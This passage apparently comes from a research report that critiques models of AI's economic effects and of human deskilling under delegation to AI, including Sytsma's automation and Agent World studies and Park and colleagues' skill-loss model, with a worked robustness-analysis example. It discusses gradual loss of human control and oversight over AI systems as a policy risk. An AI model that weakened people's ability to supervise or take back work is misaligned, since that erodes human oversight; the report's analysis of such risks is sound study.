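| Machines do their own task ten times better (vertical) | 1.8 | 1.65 | 91% |
| Machines also supply ten units of the human task (horizontal) | 10.5 | 0.45 | 4% |

Vertical automation makes the human task the bottleneck, so workers' income more than triples. Once machines compete with people at that task too, output rises almost sixfold and workers' income falls below its starting level.

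Workers' gain from vertical automation depends on the tasks being complements. If one task can replace the other, so that output is the average of M and H, the same tenfold improvement raises output to 5.5 but leaves workers' income at 0.50. Sytsma made the degree of complementarity one of the uncertain inputs because nobody knows how complementary tasks will be when AI is more capable.

### The 81 policy packages

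Sytsma simulated 81 policies in thousands of futures. Each policy was a different package of incentives and disincentives for automation, and the futures differed in their rates of automation, the size of the productivity improvements, and complementarity.

The study measured income and inequality by their compound annual growth rates:

Annual growth rate = (final value / initial value)^(1 / number of years) − 1

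A growth rate measures change rather than level, so an economy that starts out very unequal and stays that way has no growth in inequality. Sytsma also calculated each package's regret and its robustness, defined as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across the futures. This measure of robustness is a version of Starr's criterion.

All the best-performing policy packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Comprehensive packages also strongly encouraged horizontal automation, the spread of machines to new tasks, while targeted packages moderated it. Which type performed better depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads through the economy on its own. A government could therefore start with the vertical incentives and treat those two conditions as signposts for its policy on horizontal automation.

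Several approaches achieved moderate growth, but the options narrowed as the growth target rose. Growth fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy required increasingly specific technological conditions and policy choices, even if the government accepted more inequality. Part of this narrowing is mathematically unavoidable, because raising a minimum standard can never increase the share of futures in which a policy package meets it.

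Sytsma suggests strong incentives for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation for governments that want to at least maintain historical growth while managing inequality. RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Impacts* (2025), a newsletter item about the study, calls this an "asymmetric approach". Governments could pursue it through labor organizations, professional standards and the tax system, without necessarily creating new restrictions.

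The approach would be hard to apply because officials would have to tell the two kinds of automation apart. A single software update might make a bank's loan screening more accurate and also let the software interview applicants. Sytsma recommends research on metrics that could separate the two kinds at the level of a firm or an industry. Until such metrics exist, a firm has a strong incentive to describe its automation as vertical.

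### Agent World and Tool World

Five months later, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated how much output a society would give up by keeping AI under human direction. The report compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems work without supervision at least as well as people do, and can copy themselves. The difference appears in the equations for output:

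Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ω × N)]^0.65

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers that one agent can replace. If ω is 5, a million agents add as much labor as five million people.

The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware, C, and on χ, the number of agents that each unit of it can support:

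N = χ × C

This creates a feedback loop because agents raise output, part of which pays for hardware that supports more agents. Hardware prices also fall 15% a year, to about 4% of their 2025 level by 2045. Agents do research as well, which raises A, although each advance takes more effort as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI only makes human researchers more productive, and the workforce grows no faster than the population. Sytsma therefore calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising.

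The study graded its inputs by the strength of the evidence for them. The table lists those that varied.

| Input | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output saved and invested | 20% to 30% | Well established |
| Share of output invested in computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% | Weak |
| Boost to a human researcher from AI tools | 10% to 90% | Weak |
| Production work of one agent, relative to a person (ω) | 1 to 10 times | Highly speculative |
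| Research work of one agent, relative to a person | 1 to 20 times | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of computing (χ) | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Earliest year in which agents can multiply themselves | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| Response of agent numbers to cheaper computing | 0.1 to 1.0 | Pure speculation |
| Effect of AI researchers on how hard new ideas are to find | −0.03 to +0.03 | Pure speculation |

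Sytsma drew 1,000 sets of values by Latin hypercube sampling and ran both worlds from 2025 to 2045 with each set.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Sytsma reports that Agent World grew faster than Tool World by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. The mean is higher because the gap exceeded 10 points in some runs. Those runs have an even larger effect on the estimated size of the economy. On average, Agent World's output in 2045 was about 3.6 times Tool World's. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, it would be only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years, which is a better guide to a typical run.

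### Which inputs produced the gap

To find out which inputs mattered most, Sytsma trained a random forest of regression trees to predict the growth gap, then shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. By this measure, the most important input was χ, the conversion of computing into agents. The share of output invested in computing hardware and the research productivity of agents also scored high.

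The same three inputs best predicted the 2% of runs in which Tool World grew faster. Agents in those runs were inefficient and short of hardware, and Tool World's annual growth was only about 0.1 percentage points higher on average.

These scores depend partly on the range given to each parameter. The highest value of χ is 1,000 times the lowest, while the highest research productivity is only 20 times the lowest, so varying χ could change the result more. How an analyst spreads the draws within each range also matters. An even spread puts 90% of the futures above a χ of 0.001, whereas a spread that gives each factor of ten equal weight puts only a third of them there. The second spread would produce fewer futures with cheap agents and probably a smaller average gap.

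Agents' share of the research workforce was also closely related to growth. Agent World gained little when agents made up less than 25% of researchers, but when they made up 90% or more, its yearly growth by 2045 was higher by 15, 25 or 30 percentage points (the report gives all three figures in different places). Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may therefore capture only a fraction of the benefits.

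That conclusion doesn't follow from these runs alone. The share of AI researchers was a result of each run, not a policy choice. It stayed low in futures where agents were expensive or hardware was scarce, and growth in those futures would have been slow under any policy. A government that capped the share at 50% in a future with cheap, capable agents might get much better results than those runs suggest. Testing this would require adding the cap to the model as a policy and running it in every future.

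### Why this is not a search for a robust policy

The October study is a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws uncertain inputs at random and describes the spread of the results. It shares some tools with RDM, including the sampling method and the use of trees to find important inputs. But it compares two fixed extremes, without RDM's rounds of testing and revision. Its importance scores show which inputs matter but not the limits at which the better choice changes, which a PRIM box would give.

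A search for robust policies would have found little anyway. Sytsma assumes that Agent World has solved the problems of AI safety, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and control. The model also has no unemployment, unrest or rival countries. Output is the only measure and agents cannot do harm, so Agent World is the better choice in 98% of futures almost by construction.

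Agent World is also favored by the assumption of perfect substitution, which means that agents can replace any amount of human labor. The May study instead treated the relationship between tasks as uncertain. Sytsma acknowledges that if agents and people turn out to be complements, a small human workforce would limit Agent World too.

The report comes closer to RDM when it estimates how large Tool World's omitted benefits, such as safety, would have to be to make up for the lost output. For a planner with little aversion to risk, they would have to be worth 2.8 times the output of 2025. For a very risk-averse planner the figure is 1.2 times, because such a planner gives less weight to the few runs with enormous growth. These figures count output only up to 2045. If the growth gap continued after that, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times.

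People can use these thresholds like the odds in the carbon tax study. Suppose someone considers a permanent loss of human control as bad as losing 100 years of present output. By a rough expected-value calculation, they should prefer Tool World if they expect it to lower the probability of that loss by more than about 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Someone who expects a smaller reduction should prefer Agent World, unless they consider the loss even worse.

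The study also suggests how strong the pressure to hurry could be. In the median run, bringing forward by one year the date when agents can multiply themselves was worth about 60% of a year's output, or 5% for each month. These are gains to the whole economy, so they don't measure what a single firm would earn by moving first. They suggest that a government that counted only output would find even a short delay hard to defend.

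### Adding human control to the scores

Neither study measures human control, so a policy package could be robust by either study's standards and still leave people less able to take decisions back.

This could happen even with vertical automation, the most consistent recommendation of the May study. Improving an automated task doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs, but it can make the task harder to supervise. When loan software rarely makes mistakes, bank staff have fewer reasons to check its decisions and fewer chances to practice making their own. But better software might also explain its decisions more clearly. Limits on horizontal automation could help preserve human control if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, that control depends partly on the need for human labor. Overall, the asymmetric approach could strengthen or weaken human control, and results for income and inequality don't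 show which.

The table shows how a control measure could change the ranking of packages. The numbers are invented and count successes in 100 futures.

| Package | Meets economic goals | Keeps control above a set limit | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage both kinds of automation | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Encourage vertical, limit horizontal | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| Encourage vertical, limit horizontal, require regular human practice | 65 | 75 | 55 |

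On economic goals alone, the second package ranks first and the one with human practice ranks last. Including control reverses the order of those two. An analyst can't calculate the last column from the other two because it depends on how far the two sets of futures overlap. A package that meets the economic goals in 80 futures and the control limit in 45 could meet both in anywhere from 25 to 45, so the model has to record control in every run.

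Leaving out an objective also affects which policies analysts consider. The 81 packages contain incentives and disincentives for automation, and a rule requiring staff to practice without AI does not obviously fit among them. If such a rule slowed growth slightly and did nothing to reduce inequality, an evolutionary search that scored only growth and inequality would discard it before analysts saw it.

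The October study already offers a crude measure of control, which is the share of researchers who are human. If a run counted as a failure when people made up 10% of researchers or less, every run in the group with the largest growth advantage would fail. The futures that most favor Agent World economically would then count against it. The measure is crude because a few people might still direct the research that agents carry out, while a large human staff might merely approve work it doesn't understand. The model can't distinguish these cases. Its human workers never lose skills, and the share of people who do research rises by 1.8% a year regardless of the number of agents.

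Other work on AI and the economy has focused more on control. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay from Google DeepMind's policy institute, evaluate eleven economic policies for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They assess agency and democratic empowerment separately from welfare and resilience, so a policy that makes people richer is not assumed to give them more say. They also assess how durable each policy would be across scenarios.

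*Infinite Potential*, a 2026 RAND report by Sytsma, Anton Shenk and two colleagues, draws on 26 tabletop games about economic crises caused by AGI. People from government, business and civil society played them between April 2025 and May 2026. The games are set in a period when technical control, economic stability and social legitimacy could collapse together. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. Such games can bring out responses and failures that a modeler hadn't thought of, but 26 games can't show how a given policy would perform across thousands of futures. Testing that requires a model in which delegation to AI can change what people are able to do.

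## A model of delegation and declining human skill

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a model of this kind with two variables, each between 0 and 1. Human skill, H, is the share of full competence that people still have, and delegation, D, is the share of tasks they hand to AI. The model assumes that people need some skill to learn more, learn only by practicing, and forget what they don't use. The title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilize predator and prey populations. In the model, better AI destabilizes a society that could have kept its skills with weaker AI.

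### The two equations

Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

The term before the minus sign represents learning, with a basic rate α. The factor (1 − D) is the share of tasks that people still do themselves, so learning stops when they delegate everything. Learning is slow for beginners, because H + ε is small, and near mastery, because 1 − H is small. The constant ε, set at 0.01, represents education and training, which let people with no skill start learning. The term after the minus sign represents forgetting, which increases with the rate β, people's current skill and the share of tasks they delegate.

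The standard values are 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β. If people have 80% of full skill and delegate 10% of tasks, skill rises by about 0.005 per time step. If they delegate half, it falls by about 0.008.

Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ × (K − H) × D × (1 − D) + δ × D × (1 − D) × D̄

K is AI capability, measured on the same scale as human skill, H. People delegate more when K is above H, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. The δ term is social pressure, which grows with D̄, the average delegation in the population. The factor D × (1 − D) makes delegation change slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

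If everyone is alike, D̄ equals D, and delegation falls only when H is greater than K + (δ/γ) × D. The standard values of γ and δ are both 0.5, so skill must exceed AI capability by more than the share delegated. With K at 0.85, that becomes impossible once people delegate more than 15% of tasks, because skill cannot exceed 1. Delegation then keeps growing however skilled they are. This is a strong assumption, since nobody in the model looks ahead and no employer or government can order people to do the tasks themselves again.

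### Two stable states and a boundary

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable states, each of which the system returns to after a small disturbance. In the autonomous state, people have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the dependent state, they have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1).

Between them lies a saddle point, which works like a mountain pass between two valleys. Both rates of change are zero there, but almost any disturbance sends the system down one side or the other. A boundary through the saddle point separates the starting points that lead to autonomy from those that lead to dependence. Setting both rates to zero gives its position (leaving out the tiny ε):

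D = α(1 − H) / [α(1 − H) + β] and D = γ(H − K) / δ

With the standard values, the two lines cross here:

| AI capability K | Skill at the saddle point | Delegation at the saddle point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

As AI improves, the saddle point moves towards the autonomous state, so a smaller disturbance is enough to tip people into dependence. The saddle point and the autonomous state meet at K = 1, and above that value only the dependent state is stable.

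### Recovery from near-zero skill

Learning depends on existing skill, so recovery starts very slowly. At H = 0, even if people stop using AI entirely, skill grows by only 0.0005 per step. Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They report in their supplement that regaining half of full skill takes about 2,000 steps, but elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as 77.8 steps.

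The skill equation supports the lower figure. With D at zero, its exact solution gives 92 steps from no skill to half skill, and 78 steps from a skill of 0.01. The 2,000 steps equal 1/(αε), which assumes learning stays at its initial pace, but learning speeds up as skill returns. People who delegate everything take about 154 steps to lose 99% of their skill. If those 154 steps were a decade, going from no skill to half skill would take about six years. Recovery takes longer with a smaller ε, which might represent a profession that has lost its teachers and manuals, but each tenfold cut in ε adds only about 46 steps.

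Delegation makes the dependent state hard to leave. In the model, people with little skill have every reason to use AI, so they never begin the practice that would restore their skill. The recovery times apply only if people lose access to AI or decide to stop using it. The model therefore shows why people might never try to recover lost skill, but it doesn't show that the skill is irrecoverable.

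### The simulation

The researchers then simulated 100 people who differ slightly. At the start, their skill is about 0.8 and they delegate about 10% of their tasks. In each step, each person either delegates and forgets a little or practices and learns a little, with some random variation. Each person then adjusts how much they delegate in response to AI capability, their own skill and what the others do. In 5% of steps, the AI fails and everyone has to work without it. A run lasts 200 steps, and the outcome measured is their average skill over the last 20.

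The researchers ran the model 50 times at each of 50 values of K from 0.50 to 0.99, for 2,500 runs. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the skill equation to each average, assuming that people stop delegating completely.

| AI capability K | Mean skill at the end | Steps to regain half of full skill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 | None needed |
| 0.85 | 0.594 | None needed |
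| 0.90 | 0.162 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 57 |

Mean skill falls fastest at a K of about 0.85, where an increase of 0.01 in AI capability lowers it by about 0.12. The researchers call this point the critical threshold, K*. This drop is steep, but every falling curve has a steepest point, so finding a K* in every test does not by itself prove that skill collapses suddenly.

In the equations alone, the autonomous state disappears only at K = 1. Park and colleagues explain the earlier collapse by random fluctuations, which push people across the boundary. The starting point also matters. Solving the two equations from the simulation's average starting point, with K at only 0.78, leaves almost no skill after 200 steps, whereas skill stayed above 0.80 in the simulation. The difference may come partly from scope, the share of tasks that AI can do, which the researchers set at 0.7. Scope doesn't appear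 in the equations or in the supplement's step-by-step description of the simulation, so readers can't derive the threshold of 0.85 from the published material.

AI failures protect skill because they force people to practice, just as a rule requiring regular work without AI would. With K at 0.90, raising the share of steps with a failure from zero to 25% raised final skill from 0.127 to 0.346. The size of this effect is uncertain because the main results give a skill of 0.16 when AI fails in 5% of steps, but the supplement describes a run with the same K and failure rate that settles near 0.35.

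People who delegate one task could make up for the lost skill by spending the time they save on another. A version of the model with two skills tests this possibility. When people put all the freed time into the second skill, their combined skill ended slightly above its starting level, but only while AI was good at the first task and poor at the second. Once AI was good at both, people lost both skills.

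### How far the threshold moves

The supplement reports how K* changes with five other inputs.

| Input | Range tested | Range of K* |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting rate β | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.825 to 0.915 |
| Learning rate α | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.865 to 0.915 |
| Social pressure δ | 0 to 2 | 0.845 to 0.895 |
| Scope | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.865 to 0.925 |
| Response to the skill gap γ | 0.01 to 0.50 | 0.875 to 0.905 |

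The threshold stays between about 0.82 and 0.92, which the paper presents as evidence that it is robust. But the researchers varied these inputs one at a time and held the others at their standard values. By Saltelli's geometric argument, such runs leave at least 84% of the combinations of five inputs untested. The runs also come from an earlier round of tests with different standard values, which is why three of the ranges in the table exclude 0.855, the threshold under the current values.

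The researchers did vary some inputs together for other purposes, and the results suggest that the inputs interact. They measured how much final skill rises when the AI fails in 20% of steps and K is 0.90. With a scope of 0.3, increasing the forgetting rate from 0.02 to 0.10 raised this benefit from 1.2-fold to 3-fold. With a scope of 0.9, the same change raised it from 3-fold to 11-fold. A threshold that barely moves when one input changes could therefore move much further when several change at once.

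### The evidence for the forgetting rates

Park and colleagues estimated β from four kinds of skill, using the formula

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

| Skill | Observation | Time | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School exams | Students who had used GPT-4 scored 17% below a control group | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | Doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
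| Finding one's way | An inferred decline of 30% among GPS users | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying | 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness | About 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Each rate comes from a single observation, which can always be fitted exactly by adjusting one parameter. A straight-line decline would fit just as well, so these calculations cannot test the shape of the model, as the researchers acknowledge. They also say that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but that compares a rate per session with a rate per month. When both are expressed per month, the colonoscopy rate alone is about 43 times the rate for pilots.

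Some of the observations don't measure forgetting. The students were compared with others who had studied without AI, so the gap may mean that they learned less rather than lost skill they once had. For pilots, the researchers treat a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill. If most pilots had been only just good enough to pass, a much smaller loss could have made that many fail. The GPS figure rests on a correlation, which measures how closely two things move together but not how large the decline was. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 drivers and retested only 13 of them three years later.

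The colonoscopy result has drawn the most direct challenge. In the study, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was in routine use and 22.4% afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes before-and-after comparisons like this as a signal that needs testing, because other things may have changed at the same time.

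In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and counted those that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
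| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error narrowly rules out a relative fall of 21%. But the trial is small, and its measure would miss a loss of skill at spotting smaller growths. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience during the trial, which could hide some deskilling. Together, the two studies make 0.02 per week a doubtful estimate, and a rate near zero is a serious possibility for this kind of work.

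### The school test scores

In their main test, the researchers fitted the skill equation to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The scores came from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and the researchers used internet adoption as the measure of delegation. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation with three parameters. Two simpler models fit slightly more closely but use 16 and 30 parameters. The Bayesian information criterion penalizes extra parameters, and lower scores are better. The skill equation scores 521, and the other two models score 547 and 541.

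That advantage may come from how the researchers counted parameters. The equation also requires a starting skill for each of the 15 countries, and the count of three leaves those values out. Including them would add about 69 points to the equation's score and put it behind both alternatives.

Internet adoption is also a poor measure of delegation, since a teenager with a phone may still do mathematics by hand. The falling scores could have other causes. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018 and by another 17 between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues accept that the analysis cannot establish cause. It also tests only half of the model, because they supplied delegation as an input instead of using the second equation to predict it.

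The two stable states and the threshold have therefore not been observed. The researchers acknowledge this and describe K* as a hypothesis. Other equations are possible. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), for example, unused skill drifts towards a default level that need not be zero.

### Putting a number on AI capability

To connect K to real systems, the researchers divided AI scores by expert human scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. They capped each ratio at 1 and averaged the results.

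| Model | Date | Average K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.96 |

The table is now a historical record, since AI passed the threshold on its scale in 2023 and the cap leaves little room to measure later progress. Test scores also measure K only roughly. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result alone reduces its average to 0.83, below the threshold, and in the simulation a difference that small near K* has a large effect on skill. The researchers point out that test scores also overstate how well AI does many real jobs. People may also delegate for reasons that have little to do with capability, such as cost.

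### Whether lost skill means lost control

Even a perfect model of people's skill might not show how much control they have. The case for using skill as a proxy for control starts from the fact that people cannot correct work they don't understand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise AI agents stop doing the work that taught them to recognize mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. Automation handles the routine cases and leaves people the rare, difficult ones, which they are too out of practice to handle well.

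Mitchell and her co-authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They respond that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow and approve as they happen. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it doesn't show how much skill people will lose.

Supervision takes more than skill. According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a person who intervenes needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. They warn that some organizations give supervisors responsibility without that power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists competence and authority as separate conditions, and says that overriding the AI should not harm a person's career. For example,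 a radiologist might be able to read every scan but work for an employer that punishes anyone who slows the queue. In the model this radiologist has full skill, yet the AI's errors go through. Errors can also go through when there is too much work to review, since AI agents may act faster than even an expert can check.

People can also keep control over work they cannot do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A hospital's directors may be unable to read a scan but still decide which system reads scans, order an independent audit and replace a system that performs badly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of programmers, most of whom no longer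 write the low-level instructions that a processor runs. Modern programming languages let them build more complex software that still does roughly what they intend. AI tools for checking other AI systems might help supervisors in the same way, although Chan and colleagues also warn that people who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors.

The directors' control depends on having an alternative to the AI system. If no person at any hospital can read scans, and every available AI system makes the same mistake, the directors can still switch theirs off, but patients will get no diagnosis. The directors have then lost control of diagnosis under Chin and colleagues' definition, because they can no longer achieve their goal. Lost skill is most serious where only a person could replace the AI.

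It also matters who keeps the skill, which an average doesn't show. Gaube and colleagues say organizations can divide oversight among people who correct single outputs, developers who watch for declining performance and officers who enforce the rules. A society would have an average H of 0.05, about the same as the simulation's result at K = 0.95, if 5% of people remained experts and everyone else lost the skill, or if everyone had 5% of full skill. In the first case, the experts might still audit the systems and train others, but in the second nobody could do either.

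Preserving skill may not be enough either. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) simulated people working with AI and found that, even with no loss of skill, the pair never did better than its stronger member alone. The pair did better only when the researchers added a term that let human skill contribute to the joint result. Their simulation concerns performance, not authority, but it suggests that skilled people make little difference if the work is organized so that nobody uses their judgment. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people across whole societies could similarly stay skilled and still lose influence once firms and governments no longer needed their labor.

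Park and colleagues' model has no variable for authority. An analyst who defines failure as low skill will miss futures in which capable people have no say, and will count some futures as failures even though less capable people can still change course. Skill is a better proxy for a narrower kind of control, the ability to take work back and do it without AI. Analysts could also check this ability directly by periodically testing people with the AI turned off, as Di Santi and Florida propose.

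## Searching the delegation model: a worked example

No published study seems to have applied scenario discovery to a model of AI delegation, so this section uses an example made for this report. The skill equation comes from Park and colleagues, but the results are not theirs. The example has one policy and two uncertain inputs, so all the futures fit on a square and a reader can check the search by hand. The percentages are shares of the square's area, not estimates of how likely people are to lose control.

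### A rule that reserves work for people

The policy is mandatory practice, which requires people to do a share m of all tasks without AI. Aviation has a mild version, since the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low.

The rule caps delegation D at 1 − m. The example assumes that competition pushes delegation up to this cap and holds it there, so D = 1 − m. It also assumes that AI capability K is above 0.5. People in the model delegate more whenever AI is more capable than they are, so those whose skill has fallen below 0.5 have no reason to delegate less than the rule allows.

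Skill stops changing when learning and forgetting balance. With α as the learning rate and β as the forgetting rate, and without the small relearning term, that happens when

α × H × (1 − H) × m = β × H × (1 − m)

Solving for H gives the resting level of skill:

H* = 1 − (β/α) × (1 − m)/m

If the result is negative, skill falls to zero. Suppose people keep 20% of tasks, so that (1 − m)/m is 4. If the forgetting rate is 5% of the learning rate, skill settles at 0.8. At 30%, the formula gives −0.2, so people lose the skill entirely.

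A future counts as a loss of control if H* is below 0.5, a level that Park and colleagues also mark as a "resilience threshold" in their chart of practice policies. Low skill stands in here for a narrow kind of lost control, the inability to take work back and do it without AI. Putting 0.5 into the formula shows that the rule fails when

β/α > m / [2 × (1 − m)]

The relearning term would raise skill by only about 0.01 near this limit, so leaving it out makes little difference.

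### Where a 20% rule fails

The example samples futures with α spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β evenly from 0 to 0.125. These ranges include the standard rates in Park and colleagues' simulation and the rates they fitted to data, but not the β of 0.5 that they used in one broader exploration of the model. A 20% rule fails when β is more than one eighth of α. With β capped at 0.125, that boundary is the diagonal of the sampled range, so the rule fails in half of all futures.

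PRIM would start with the whole square and cut thin slices off its edges. The slices with the fewest failures are those with the fastest learning and those with the slowest forgetting, and the search would alternate between them. The table shows some of the intermediate boxes, with areas instead of run counts.

| Box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 50% | 100% |
| α below 0.9, β above 0.0125 | 60% | 98% |
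| α below 0.8, β above 0.025 | 72% | 92% |
| α below 0.7, β above 0.0375 | 84% | 82% |
| α below 0.6, β above 0.05 | 94% | 68% |
| α below 0.5, β above 0.0625 | 100% | 50% |

An analyst might choose the box with 84% density and 82% coverage and call it "slow learning, fast forgetting". That is a fair summary, but the box misclassifies some futures badly. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.02, skill settles at only 0.2, yet this future lies outside the box because forgetting is slow in absolute terms. If α is 0.65 and β is 0.04, the future lies inside the box, but skill settles at about 0.75.

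Adding more boxes would increase coverage only slowly. Ter Horst and colleagues point out that PRIM can only approximate a slanted boundary in steps. If every box must have a density of 100%, one box covers 50% of the failures, three cover 75% and seven cover 87.5%. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four regions, which would leave about a quarter of the failures uncovered.

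### One rule on a ratio

A single rule, β/α above 0.125, has 100% density and 100% coverage. It works because the two rates enter the formula for H* only as a ratio. Describing the failing region in terms of α and β separately made it look more complicated than it is.

An analyst could have guessed this without solving the equation, because both inputs are rates per unit of time. Measuring time in months instead of weeks multiplies both by about four but can't change the level at which skill settles. That level can therefore depend only on a quantity in which the unit of time cancels out, and the simplest is the ratio of the two inputs. Before running PRIM on any model, it helps to add the ratios of inputs that share a unit to the data.

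*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* reaches a similar form from different equations. When delegation is fixed, skill in its main model settles at

m / [m + Δ × (1 − m)]

where Δ is the strength of decay relative to learning. Again, one relative rate determines the outcome for a given m.

Ratios discard information about speed. Under a 20% rule, skill settles at 0.4 when α is 0.8 and β is 0.12. It settles at the same level when both rates are a tenth as large, but the decline takes ten times as long. If failure meant "skill below 0.5 within ten years", the ratio alone would no longer separate the failures from the successes. Ratios also add many candidate inputs to the search. Ten inputs that share a unit form 45 pairs, and a search over 45 extra inputs is more likely to find one that fits by chance. An analyst who finds a good ratio should test it on new runs.

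To estimate the ratio, a trial would have to measure both how quickly staff forget a skill and how quickly they relearn it, using the same unit of time. An employer who knows only that its staff forget quickly can't tell whether the rule will work, because quick relearning could make up for it.

### How much work to reserve

A larger reserved share raises the ratio that people can tolerate.

| Share reserved for people | Rule fails if β/α exceeds | Futures that fail |
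|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.056 | 78% |
| 20% | 0.125 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.214 | 29% |
| 40% | 0.333 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.500 | 13% |

Going from 10% to 20% prevents failure in 28% of the futures, while going from 40% to 50% prevents it in only about 6%. The remaining failures at 50% are in a thin wedge where people learn very slowly.

No share short of 100% removes that wedge. As α approaches zero, β/α grows without limit, and any rule that permits some delegation fails somewhere. A planner who wants a rule that never fails has to exclude the slowest learning from the ensemble first. If R is the highest ratio left in the ensemble, the smallest share that never fails is

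m = 2R / (1 + 2R)

Whether a rule holds in every future depends on the sampled limits as well as the rule. If α is at least 0.1, the highest ratio is 1.25 and the rule has to reserve about 71% of tasks. If α is at least 0.2, the highest ratio is 0.625 and about 56% is enough. A rule that reserves 60% therefore holds in every future when the range for α starts at 0.2, but fails in about 1.5% of them when it starts at 0.1.

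### How the ranges shape the result

The share of futures in which a rule fails also depends on the limits of the ranges. With the same model, the 20% rule would fail in 75% of futures if the range for β ran to 0.25 instead of 0.125, and in 25% if it stopped at 0.0625.

This conflicts with an idea behind much of robust decision making, which Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) call scenario neutrality in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*. The idea is that if analysts sample evenly over a wide enough range, the way they generate the futures should not affect how robust a policy is. In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, Quinn and colleagues (2020) note that supposedly neutral analyses make implicit assumptions about the ranges and independence of the uncertain factors.

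According to Ciullo and colleagues, Quinn's team studied the Upper Basin of the Colorado River using historical flows, reconstructions of ancient flows, future projections, and all three together. The choice of data dramatically changed the sampled ranges, the factors that appeared critical, and the robustness scores. In another study, of an imaginary lake, different sampling techniques changed the robustness scores but not the ranking of the options.

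The figure of 50% in the delegation example also depends on the assumption that α and β are independent. Every combination in the square counts as equally plausible, but skills that people learn quickly may also be skills they lose quickly. The 20% rule would never fail if β were always one tenth of α, and it would always fail if β were always one seventh of α.

Ciullo and colleagues offer a cheap way to test how much the spread of futures matters. Instead of running the model again, the analyst gives each existing run a weight:

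Weight = how likely the run is under a person's beliefs / how likely it was under the original sampling

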